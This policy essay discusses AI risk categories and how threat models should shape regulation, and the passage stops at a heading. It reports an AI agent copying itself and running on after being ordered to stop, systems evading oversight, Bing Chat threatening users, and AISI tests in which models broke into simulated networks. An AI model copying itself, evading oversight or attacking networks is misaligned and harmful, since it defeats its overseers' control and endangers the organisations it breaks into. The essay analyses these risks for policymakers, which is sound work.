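# Identifying the dangers of advanced AI before regulating it: why agreement on the risks matters for policy design

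## What does it mean to have an agreed picture of AI risk?

Governments have begun to regulate artificial intelligence (AI), and much of the recent debate is about general-purpose AI. These models can write text and code, analyse images and do many other tasks, whereas older software did one job. People who want them regulated often agree that the technology is dangerous but disagree about what the danger is. Some fear that a terrorist could get expert help with virology from a chatbot. Others fear faulty software in a hospital, a future system that nobody can switch off, or an arms race between states. A rule aimed at one of these dangers may do little about the others.

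In 2023, the British government's white paper on AI favoured light rules that would not put off investors, while the prime minister was raising AI safety with other countries. *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023), a briefing for UK policymakers, traced this mismatch to a lack of clarity and consensus about how to conceive and sort the risks. It found that the UK lacked a shared risk picture, meaning an account of which harms AI could cause, how they could come about, how likely and severe they are, and who could prevent them. People disagree about whether lawmakers need such a picture before they choose rules.

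### Hazard, threat model and risk

A hazard is something that could cause harm, even if it hasn't yet. A wet floor is a hazard, and so is a model that can explain how to grow a dangerous virus. As Chin (2025) points out in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, the hazard may even be what makes the product useful, since the biological knowledge that would help an attacker also helps medical researchers.

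A threat model describes a specific route from an AI system to a harm, including the actor, the steps and the conditions needed. Chin builds such routes from a hazard, an event that releases it, and a consequence. In the biological case, the hazard is the capable model, the event is the release of a germ or toxin, and the consequence is mass injury and death. For this to happen, a developer must train and release a biological design tool, and a malicious person must get hold of it, then design the agent, produce it and spread it. Each step has its own conditions. The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States and infected 17 others, came from someone with sophisticated laboratory equipment and the skill to grow, dry and store purified spores. The worry is that AI could supply some of that skill to people who lack it.

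In cybersecurity, the word "threat" implies an attacker. Some AI harms have no attacker, so Chin prefers "risk pathway". The drafters of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also avoided "threat". The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific survey that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, uses "threat modelling" more broadly, to mean working out how a system could be exploited, misused or otherwise cause harm. This broader sense suits AI better because the actor in a threat model can then be a criminal, a careless engineer or the AI system itself.

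Risk brings in magnitude. Bengio and colleagues define it as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm, and the simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them:

expected harm = probability × severity

Suppose, with invented figures, that a threat model describes a catastrophe that would kill a million people and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year. The expected harm is 1,000 deaths a year, the same as for a fault that is certain to kill 1,000 people every year. Few governments would treat the two alike. Officials would see the fault's deaths in the statistics and have reason to fix it, whereas the catastrophe will probably not happen this year or next, and would overwhelm hospitals if it did. A picture of the risk therefore has to give both probability and severity, not only their product. A threat model can also be good without showing how large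 the risk is. Chin, for example, maps the routes to six catastrophic dangers and deliberately assigns them no probabilities.

### Four kinds of danger

By 2019, most writers divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) described this as the prevailing approach and argued that it considers only the last link in the causal chain, meaning the person who abused the technology or the system that misbehaved. They proposed adding a third, structural perspective. Later writers have increasingly treated loss of control as a separate, fourth category.

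Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. A fraudster who clones a voice to trick a bank customer is misusing AI, even if the system is working as its makers designed it.

An accident is unintended harm from an AI system that fails or is used wrongly while people can still correct or stop it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and hits something. The manufacturer can recall the car and fix the software.

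Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. For example, a company might use an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, to manage its servers. The agent might copy itself to machines elsewhere and keep running after the company orders it to stop. Bengio and colleagues classify such scenarios as "malfunctions", alongside ordinary unreliability, and in one sense they are accidents. They belong in a separate category because recall and repair, the usual response to an accident, may no longer be possible.

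Structural risk is harm that arises from the way AI changes incentives and power among firms, states and citizens, with no single culprit or failure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped one state track another's missile submarines, the second state might fear losing its deterrent and so escalate early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. They compare this to the railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables forced quick, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise and, on one much-debated reading, helped cause the First World War.

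Zwetsloot and Dafoe also offer a practical test for telling the perspectives apart, which is to ask whose behaviour would have to change. With misuse, a malicious person would need different motives or less access. With an accident, an engineer would need to be more competent or cautious. With a structural risk, changing any one person's behaviour barely reduces the danger, because the next person faces the same pressures. Loss of control fits the test less neatly, because some of the behaviour that would have to change is the machine's.

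The same dangers have other names in the wider literature. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides them into misuse, misalignment (AI systems that act against the intentions of the people who built or use them) and systemic risk, according to who or what bears primary responsibility. Bengio and colleagues also use "systemic" for roughly what Zwetsloot and Dafoe call "structural", but "systemic" has a different meaning in EU law.

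### Where the categories blur

In a hypothetical case, a criminal gang instructs an AI agent to break into hospital networks, lock the patient records and demand a ransom. To frustrate the police, the gang also tells the agent to keep copies of itself running wherever it can. The police arrest the gang, but the copies keep locking records, and nobody, including the gang, knows how to shut them down.

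This case is plainly misuse, because people set out to do damage, but from the day of the arrests it is also loss of control. The choice of label matters because each one draws attention to different people who might have prevented the harm. If the case is misuse, the obvious questions are how the gang got access to the agent and why the hospitals were easy to break into. If it is loss of control, they are why anyone built an agent that could keep running without its owners, and which computing companies were hosting the copies. Bengio and colleagues allow for this overlap, noting that a system could undermine human control because somebody designed or told it to.

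A single case can involve both accident and structural risks. In early 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its brittle vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. Better engineers might have helped, but so might different pressures on the existing team.

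Some researchers would drop the division between accidents and misuse altogether. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objects to applying it to existential risk ("x-risk"), which covers human extinction and comparable disasters. "A known side-effect is not an accident," he wrote in the discussion below the post. A developer who releases a system despite clear warnings has not misused it, but "accident" sounds too innocent. Seb Farquhar, one of the commenters, placed such negligent but unintended harm between the two categories. Others defended the split. Steven Byrnes replied that newcomers who hear a warning about AI killing everyone assume that some villain must have wanted it, so a word for the unwanted version is needed. Rob Bensinger considered a would-be dictator who builds a powerful AI and fails to make it obey. He would count that as an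 accident, because the dictator's wishes make no difference if the AI does not act on them.

Much of this disagreement is about blame, which safety engineers have a way to avoid. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies an established engineering method to AI, starts from the loss to be prevented and avoids the word "accident" so that its analysis can also cover deliberate misuse. This works well for analysing one system, but it probably leaves out too much for lawmakers, because rules apply to people and firms, and legislatures have to decide how to treat intent and negligence.

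Loss of control can overlap with structural risk. Bengio and colleagues separate an active form, in which systems evade or resist oversight, from a passive one, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they can no longer take them back. Chin models a similar gradual version, in which AI displaces human workers until people lose their livelihoods and their autonomy. This version is loss of control in its outcome but structural in how it develops. Chin offers the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010 as a distant precedent. Trading algorithms reacting to one another helped to wipe almost $1 trillion from share values before prices rebounded, all in less than half an hour, but people had spent years handing trading over to machines.

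Because risk categories overlap in these ways, they work best as a first sorting. Two people who want to find out whether they fear the same thing will learn more by comparing threat models.

### The parts of a risk picture

A full picture of AI risk requires answers to eight questions. The table gives those answers for one danger, an attack with a biological weapon that AI helped to make.

| Part | Question | Entry for an AI-aided biological attack |
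|---|---|---|
| Harm | What happens, and to whom? | Illness and death in the general population |
| Route | Through which steps, under which conditions? | An attacker gains access to a capable model, then designs, produces and releases the agent |
| Actor | Who or what causes the harm, and who could prevent it? | A malicious person or group; developers, laboratory suppliers and health authorities could each intervene |
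| Stage of the AI life cycle | Where does the danger arise? | The capability appears in training; the attack follows release |
| Likelihood | How probable is it, over what period? | Researchers disagree |
| Severity | How bad would it be? | Anything from a few deaths to a pandemic |
| Timing | When could it start, and with how much warning? | Once models give an unskilled person real help |
| Evidence | What finding would change the estimate? | A trial comparing novices who work with and without AI |

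The route and the actor depend partly on the kind of model. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are available for anyone to download, so its developer cannot later withdraw access.

Janjeva and colleagues organise their account around three stages of the AI life cycle: design, training and testing; immediate deployment and use; and longer-term spread through society. Data privacy problems and dangerous capabilities can arise in the first stage. Accidents and malicious use belong mainly to the second, and structural harms to the third. Problems at one stage can also cause harm at a later one. If developers fail to notice during testing that a model is good at deceiving people, criminals may find out after its release.

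An agreed picture of AI risk needs a shared scale of severity. Chin uses "catastrophic" for harm on the order of several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global political and social order, while AI laws set their own thresholds. People arguing about "catastrophic risk" may therefore have very different events in mind.

People most often leave the last row blank. For biological weapons, a plausible entry is an uplift study, which measures how people perform a task with and without an AI model. Such a study would bear directly on a dispute in the evidence Chin cites: one review found no support for the claim that publicly available language models significantly increase the danger, while a later study found that recent models can give significant guidance to a motivated attacker. The row is harder to fill for sudden loss of control. Chin observes that people who argue for this risk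 usually say disaster is the default result of building a superintelligent system, without spelling out the physical steps. With so few steps to examine, it is difficult to name an observation that would move a sceptic or reassure a believer. The argument could still be right, but people who accept it and people who reject it have fewer intermediate facts to check together.

### Three levels of agreement

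Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that collective norms for AI require, among other things, "a sufficiently common definition of a problem". How much agreement is sufficient depends on what the parties are agreeing about.

Legislators may agree only that a danger is possible. This commits them to little, and they may still mean different things by the same term. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed existing definitions of loss of control and found that they cover different ranges of outcomes, with significant differences between the EU's code of practice and the *International AI Safety Report*. When two legislators both call loss of control possible, one may be thinking of a chatbot that ignores an instruction and the other of the end of human government.

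Agreement on likelihood is much harder to reach. Suppose two legislators accept the same threat model for an AI-aided pandemic that would kill a million people. One puts the chance over the next decade at 1 in 100, and the other at 1 in 100,000. The expected death tolls are then 10,000 and 10. Both legislators can truthfully say they take the possibility seriously, but they will want very different laws.

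People who agree on how likely a risk is can still disagree about how much priority it deserves. A third legislator might accept the 1 in 100 estimate and still put AI-assisted fraud first, because fraud has victims today or because she doubts that any law would make the pandemic less likely. Janjeva and colleagues point out that some communities already experience harms that others face as future risks. They also write that most climate experts share basic beliefs about which risks matter most, even when they disagree about what to do, but they found no such agreement among AI experts in 2023.

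The three levels of agreement do not have to be reached in order. Two people may agree that a disaster deserves to come first even if one gives it a 10 per cent chance and the other 1 per cent. People with identical estimates also sometimes rank the dangers differently because they disagree about whose losses should count most.

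## Why identify the dangers before choosing the rules?

Legislators who disagree about which danger comes first could pass a law anyway and leave their reasons vague. The case against doing so is a short argument about how rules work:

1. A rule prevents harm by changing what some actor does at some stage of an AI system's life.
2. Threat models differ in who could prevent the harm, and at what stage.
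3. A rule that blocks one route to harm may therefore leave another open.
4. So a lawmaker who chooses a rule without a threat model may bind the wrong party, or act at the wrong time.

The first premise is almost true by definition, as long as "actor" includes people who defend against a danger as well as those who cause it. A law that pays hospitals to stockpile vaccines works by changing what hospitals do. An AI-aided biological attack and a recruitment program that marks down applications from women illustrate the second premise. The developer of a dangerous open-weight model has to act before releasing it, whereas an employer can check the recruitment program's results every month and stop using the program. Requiring a licence for frontier models would not help the rejected applicants, because the recruitment program could be far too small to need a licence.

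The conclusion is qualified with "may" because a lawmaker could hit the right target by luck, and some rules block several routes at once. The argument also depends on an unstated premise that mistakes are hard to undo. If a legislature could rewrite its AI law every month, it could find the right target by trial and error. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, gives reasons to doubt that law can change so quickly. The US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, and regulators tend to stay on the course they start on. One of the essay's examples is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress wrote to deal with home taping but the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost immediately.

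### From the harm to the target

*Mapping AI Policy*, a primer by Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) for the Institute for Law & AI, turns this reasoning into a method for lawmakers. It reports that US state legislators introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and that almost 150 became law. The media call all of them "AI legislation", whether they deal with deepfakes, biased decisions or rogue AI systems. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 is about discrimination by automated decision systems, and California's SB 53 of 2025 is about catastrophic risks from frontier models, yet news reports describe both as landmark AI laws. Curl and Rozenshtein worry that legislators who read such reports will conclude that one big AI bill is enough.

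Curl and Rozenshtein ask lawmakers to settle why they want to act, how, and on whom. As reasons to act, they list six kinds of harm: misinformation, bias in automated decisions, loss of privacy, economic harm from automation, security threats and psychological harm. One practice can fall under several of these. A shop that uses AI to charge each customer a different price may be invading their privacy, overcharging them and discriminating by race. Loss of control is not one of the six, although they present the list as illustrative, and some of the bills they count are about rogue systems.

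The "how" consists of seven questions. Lawmakers have to decide whether to prevent a harm or respond to it, and whether to weaken attackers or strengthen defences. They should also ask whether a rule would concentrate power, how early in the supply chain it should apply, whether anyone could enforce it, who could prevent the harm most cheaply, and whether regulation is the right tool at all. The answers depend heavily on the harm, as these examples from the primer show.

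| If the harm... | the rule should usually... | Example |
|---|---|---|
| is hard to reverse or arrives very fast | prevent it in advance | A deepfake in the last days of an election |
| is harmful whatever the context | act early, through chips, cloud computing or data | AI-generated sexual images of children |
| depends on the context | act later, through developers, deployers and platforms | A fake speech that might be satire |
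| comes from people the courts cannot reach | control supplies that they need, such as advanced chips | Foreign or anonymous attackers |
| comes from unpredictable failures | fall on developers and deployers | A chatbot that invents facts |
| falls on people who cannot afford to sue | rely on more than lawsuits | Small losses spread over many victims |

To consider where to regulate, Curl and Rozenshtein follow the supply chain from chip makers through cloud providers, data suppliers, model developers, deployers and online platforms to the end user. Each position has its own strengths and weaknesses. Chips are easy to count, and very few companies make the advanced ones, so a government can control them. But a chip restriction affects medical research as much as weapons research, because both use the same chips. A company that deploys an AI product knows far more than a chip maker about how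 people use it, but LawAI warns that monitoring individual uses is hard at scale and that the companies asked to do it may lack the money or the motive.

Naming the harm narrows the choice of target without settling it. If a chatbot gives plausible but false medical advice and a patient follows it, the developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added a warning, the platform could have labelled the answer, and the patient could have checked it. People who agree on what went wrong may still disagree about which precaution would have been cheapest. The primer's case for its method rests on examples like this one. The count of bills shows that legislatures were busy, but not how many sponsors lacked a clear aim or whether the laws with a clear aim worked better.

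### The precedent in risk regulation

For four decades, chemical regulators have identified hazards before choosing rules. Their model comes from the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known as the Red Book. Congress requested the study because federal agencies were struggling to defend their decisions on saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde insulation and many other substances.

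Under this model, a risk assessment has four steps. The first, hazard identification, determines whether a substance can cause a particular harm, such as cancer. Dose-response assessment then measures how the effect grows with the dose, and exposure assessment estimates how much of the substance people take in. Risk characterisation combines the results into a probability of harm. The Red Book committee distinguished these steps from risk management, the choice of what to do about the danger, partly to keep officials who wanted a certain outcome from interfering with the science. The Food and Drug Administration, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Department of Defense all came to use versions of the framework.

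The model worked less smoothly in practice. In 2009 the National Research Council reported in *Science and Decisions* that many assessments at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were taking 10 to 20 years. The agency still hadn't finished assessing trichloroethylene, a common groundwater contaminant that researchers had linked to cancer, after starting in the 1980s. Regulators kept making decisions in the meantime. When the EPA set emission standards for plywood factories, for example, it had no up-to-date cancer estimate of its own for formaldehyde, so it used another one. The Council warned that nobody knew whether decisions made without a finished assessment were protecting people's health.

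The Council kept the four steps but changed what comes before them. It said officials should first set out the options for dealing with a problem, including doing nothing, and then ask the assessors how much risk would remain under each. For an AI-aided biological attack, this would mean comparing a rule that makes developers restrict access to their models with one that makes laboratory suppliers check their customers. The assessors would study whatever might change the choice between the remedies, and would not have to settle the total size of the danger before anyone discussed a remedy.

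The precedent supports identifying a hazard before choosing a rule, but not finishing the whole assessment before thinking about rules. It also applies only imperfectly to AI. A toxicologist can give rats different doses of a solvent and count the tumours, but an AI model has no obvious equivalent of a dose, and a human attacker, unlike a solvent, will look for a way round the rule. The covering letter to the Red Book called incomplete data the basic problem in risk assessment, one that reorganising the agencies would not cure, and AI regulators have even less data to start with.

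In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a group of researchers argue that AI safety work should start from the harm people suffer, rather than from a hazard, and trace it back through all its technical and human causes. They say this work usually picks out a worrying capability of a model and then imagines how it could lead to harm, so nearly every remedy it finds is a change to the model. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the government treated the broken levees as the hazard and built a flood control system costing $14.5 billion. But run-down public services and other failing infrastructure had also contributed to the disaster, which killed nearly 1,400 people. In the essay's similar example from AI, developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, but this training can wear off during a very long conversation, and some distressed people use chatbots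 this way.

This is a good reason to include hospitals, employers and public services in a threat model, and not to assume that the developer is always the right target. It is not a reason to choose the rule first, because tracing a harm back to its causes is also a way of identifying the danger. This method is easier to apply to harms that have already happened. An AI-made pandemic has not happened, so analysts have to start with a capability and imagine how it could lead to one.

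### Does "before" mean waiting for proof?

A demand to understand the danger first can easily become an excuse for doing nothing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that this happened with tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when industries called for more research in order to delay regulation. The paper presents three quotations saying that the evidence is too weak to act on, hides their sources, and invites readers to guess which are about AI. One comes from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about smoking in 1965, another from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the third from a letter that members of Congress sent in 2024 to oppose SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill.

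The similarity of the quotations proves less than it seems to, because people who oppose a rule against something harmless also say that the evidence is weak, and they are right. Casper and colleagues chose cases in which the alarm turned out to be justified. Winter and Bullock, by contrast, cite nuclear power, which they think regulators restricted too much. They estimate that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that cheap nuclear energy would have prevented.

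A better part of the objection is that evidence about some dangers is never produced or never published. Companies hold much of the information about AI risk, and they publish what suits them. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and a disaster that has never happened leaves no data. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and engineers neglected the warnings partly because of that record. If lawmakers act only on the evidence they have, they will keep missing the dangers that nobody has an interest in studying.

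None of this counts against having a threat model. Researchers had one for tobacco by 1965, when they could name the product that was killing people, how it reached them and the disease it caused. The tobacco industry asked for more proof. The people who now call for evidence-based AI policy do not all ask for the same thing. One group of 17 researchers wants a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policy, which leaves room for lighter rules. Casper and colleagues criticise the group's proposals as too vague to act on, and say that five of the 17 had ties to AI companies that their article did not disclose.

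The treaty to protect the ozone layer shows the difference between a threat model and proof. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who note that this prediction led people to look for the damage. Governments agreed to limit the gases in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, 13 years after the threat model but before scientists agreed on what had caused the hole over Antarctica. The negotiators knew which gases were suspected and which factories made them, so they knew whose behaviour had to change.

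AI policy seldom has a target as definite as the ozone-depleting chemicals that the Montreal Protocol restricts. A government that wanted a similar treaty to prevent a sudden loss of control over AI, for example, would have trouble deciding what to limit, because few of the people who fear such a loss explain step by step how it would happen.

### Rules that produce the evidence

Casper and colleagues propose beginning with rules that would help lawmakers learn more about the danger. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, and requiring companies to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to delay a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason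 to adopt process rules quickly, because governments use these rules to find out what they don't know.

Casper and colleagues list 15 aims for such rules. For example, developers would have to register their frontier models with the government, let independent experts assess the risks, report serious incidents, and describe how they would shut a system down. The law would protect employees who expose violations. Courts could compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors, which would make lawsuits a greater threat to careless companies. The researchers think companies will not write down enough unless forced to. Lawyers commonly advise engineers to keep worries about a product out of their emails, because an opposing lawyer might later read them out in court.

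A review of seven jurisdictions in February 2025 showed that the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 measures. The United Kingdom and the United States had each adopted only one, a government institute to study AI risks. California and New York have since passed laws that require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

The 15 aims are only partly independent of views about which danger is worst, although Casper and colleagues describe them all as "risk-agnostic". Most of the aims apply to frontier systems, so they would produce a lot of evidence about the most capable models and very little about a cheap recruitment program that discriminates. Incident reports also require a definition of an incident. If the definition covers deaths and cyberattacks but not an AI agent that copies itself to another server without permission, the government may not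 learn of early signs of loss of control. A government can collect evidence before it knows how serious a danger is, but it needs some idea of what the danger would look like.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) reach a similar position from a more sceptical starting point. They write that reducing uncertainty and disagreement about the risks is arguably the main task of a frontier AI regulator, at least for now. They conclude that what the law covers should not depend on questions nobody can yet answer, such as which properties make a model dangerous.

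Their main example of what can go wrong is SB 1047. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, after an amendment, cost over $100 million. It used this threshold as a proxy for danger, assuming that more training makes a model more capable. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, the same month OpenAI released o1, a model that improved its answers by spending longer "thinking" about each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. A threshold based directly on dangerous behaviour would have a different flaw, because it would give developers a reason not to test for that behaviour.

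Rules that depend on how people use AI have problems too. A bill that the Texas legislature considered in 2025 would have regulated any AI system that materially affected a decision about hiring, insurance or credit. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Such rules also come too late for a model that learned during training to deceive people. The model's users can't see the problem and could be deceived themselves.

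Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore regulate the company. Their sample law applies to any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI. They compare this to banking, where a failure in a firm's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drug regulators, by contrast, can approve one product at a time, because a pill does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Regulating the company would also cover dangers that do not come from any single model, such as a spy stealing a secret training method or an employee sabotaging the safety systems.

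The spending limit is easy for officials to apply, and it will probably go out of date more slowly than a limit on computing operations. But it too relies on a guess about where the danger will come from. It suits loss of control if the richest developers are likely to build the first systems capable of escaping human control. It is less suited to some kinds of misuse, because the biological design tools in Chin's pathway could come from a developer that spends less than $1 billion a year. Ball and Ramakrishnan also leave narrow, specialised systems to other laws.

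### Preparing to regulate later

Winter and Bullock would postpone most restrictions and spend the time preparing governments to regulate well. They start from four assumptions. There is a real possibility that AI will change society within ten years as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do or what risks it will bring. Governments will have to oversee it in some way because of its military uses. And it takes years to build an institution that can do this competently, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will start too late.

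Based on these assumptions, Winter and Bullock propose a programme that includes reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, better security at AI companies and higher pay for technical experts in government. They expect the burden on companies to be small. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to email the government every few months. The programme could cost taxpayers much more, which is why they call the strategy "radical". They think so much is at stake that a measure is worth funding even if it has a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing.

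This last step depends entirely on the first assumption, which they decline to defend in the essay. A legislator who thinks that AI will remain an ordinary technology has no reason to spend almost without limit to prepare for something else. The programme therefore needs agreement at least that the danger is possible, which is the first of the three levels, and probably also that it is not wildly unlikely.

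Identifying the dangers first still requires choosing between them. Winter and Bullock considered giving governments stronger emergency powers over AI, because both an AI-designed bioweapon and a system that escaped human control would call for fast action by the executive. They left these powers out because a government could use them to entrench itself or punish its opponents. They could not have weighed the danger of a slow response against the danger of government abuse without first identifying both.

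### How much has to come first

Before a legislature restricts what people may build, sell or use, the rule's sponsors should be able to say whose behaviour it would change, at what stage, and how this would interrupt a specific route to harm. They should also say what finding would persuade them that they were wrong. Rules that mainly gather information can start from a less detailed account of the danger, because a mistake in them usually does less harm. But lawmakers should not have to prove the danger before they pass any rule. Requiring proof would have delayed the Montreal Protocol, and it would keep AI regulators waiting for evidence that only regulation is likely to produce.

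How much evidence a legislature should ask for before acting depends on how much harm waiting could do. It can watch a slow, reversible harm develop and correct the law as it learns. But if the harm would be fast and permanent, the legislature may have to act on a threat model that is plausible but untested, and accept that it will sometimes restrict something harmless.

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper, describes a decision of this kind in *How I Approach AI Policy*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. In 2024 he suspected that AI models would soon create new biological and cyber risks, but he was not confident enough about the timing or nature of the threat to support SB 1047. He said publicly that he would change his mind if models learned to reflect on their own reasoning and correct their mistakes. After experimenting with o1 for a few weeks, he decided that it could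 do this, and a year later he supported SB 53. A reader replied that waiting also has a political downside. Ball himself expects the politics of AI to become cruder and more populist, so by the time he is sure which rule is wise, it may be impossible to pass.

Ball reached his position alone, and none of the four premises requires anyone else to share it. A single legislator with a good threat model could draft a well-aimed rule even if their colleagues were worried about something else. The argument shows why someone has to identify the danger before choosing a rule, but a further argument is needed to show that everyone has to agree on the danger.

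## Which rules follow if the main danger is misuse or accident?

Misuse and accidents need different rules largely because the people involved have different motives. A law against misuse has to stop people who want to do harm and will ignore any rule that gets in their way, while a law against accidents deals mostly with businesses and public bodies that would rather avoid the harm and will usually comply.

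### Where a rule can interrupt misuse

To misuse a model, an attacker has to get access to it, get useful help from it and carry out the attack. A legislature can try to keep the model away from the attacker, make the model less helpful, restrict the materials the attack needs, or make the target harder to hurt.

The best rule depends on what limits attackers. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) asks how much a lack of knowledge limits them, and how much of that knowledge a model could supply. In one experiment, two people with physics doctorates designed plausible nuclear weapons using only published literature. The nuclear material would have been much harder to get, so a chatbot that explains bomb physics probably adds little to the danger. Many ingredients for chemical and biological weapons are easy to buy, but the laboratory work is difficult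 and can injure the person doing it, so good advice could matter more there.

### What a biology trial found

Most earlier studies of AI and biological weapons asked people to plan on paper, and the few that used a laboratory had ten participants or fewer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on their own on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks ranged from measuring liquids accurately to producing a harmless virus. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. The AI models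 ran without safety classifiers, the programs that normally screen conversations for dangerous content.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, the trial's main measure, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). These numbers are too small to settle much. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group would succeed. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success.

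The researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value of 1 would mean no effect, so AI could have slightly lowered the success rate, left it unchanged, or more than doubled it. The AI group did tend to get further through the tasks. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached that step. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

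The trial is good evidence that a chatbot in mid-2025 could not turn most beginners into virologists in two months. But newer models may help more, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case. They also suggest that trained scientists, whom the trial did not include, get more out of AI because they can recognise wrong answers. The participants did not have to set up a laboratory or persuade a company to sell them DNA, so the trial did not test whether AI would help someone get past a supplier's checks.

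Whether a law requires safeguards after such a result could depend on its standard of proof. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. The trial's estimate of 0.74 to 2.62 would trigger a law that required safeguards whenever a developer could not rule out a doubling of success, but not a law that required proof that AI helps at all.

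### What the hacking tests found

The evidence that AI can help hackers is stronger. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated computer networks and measures how far AI models get in attacking them. One simulation, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack on a small company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete it. A later version succeeded in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

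AISI also measures the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability, based on how long a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke in on every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's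 *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

For a legislator, this means some expert hacking skill may soon cost a few hundred dollars. But the test was easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no security staff to respond. A misconfigured router also gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cybersecurity agency, cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, the question Hong and colleagues asked about biology, but that matters less when the model can carry out the whole attack by itself.

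Attackers already use AI. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. Engadget reports that an AI-powered hack took down some of the UK Department for Work and Pensions' online services for days. Neither report shows that the attacks would have failed without AI.

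### Limiting access to the model

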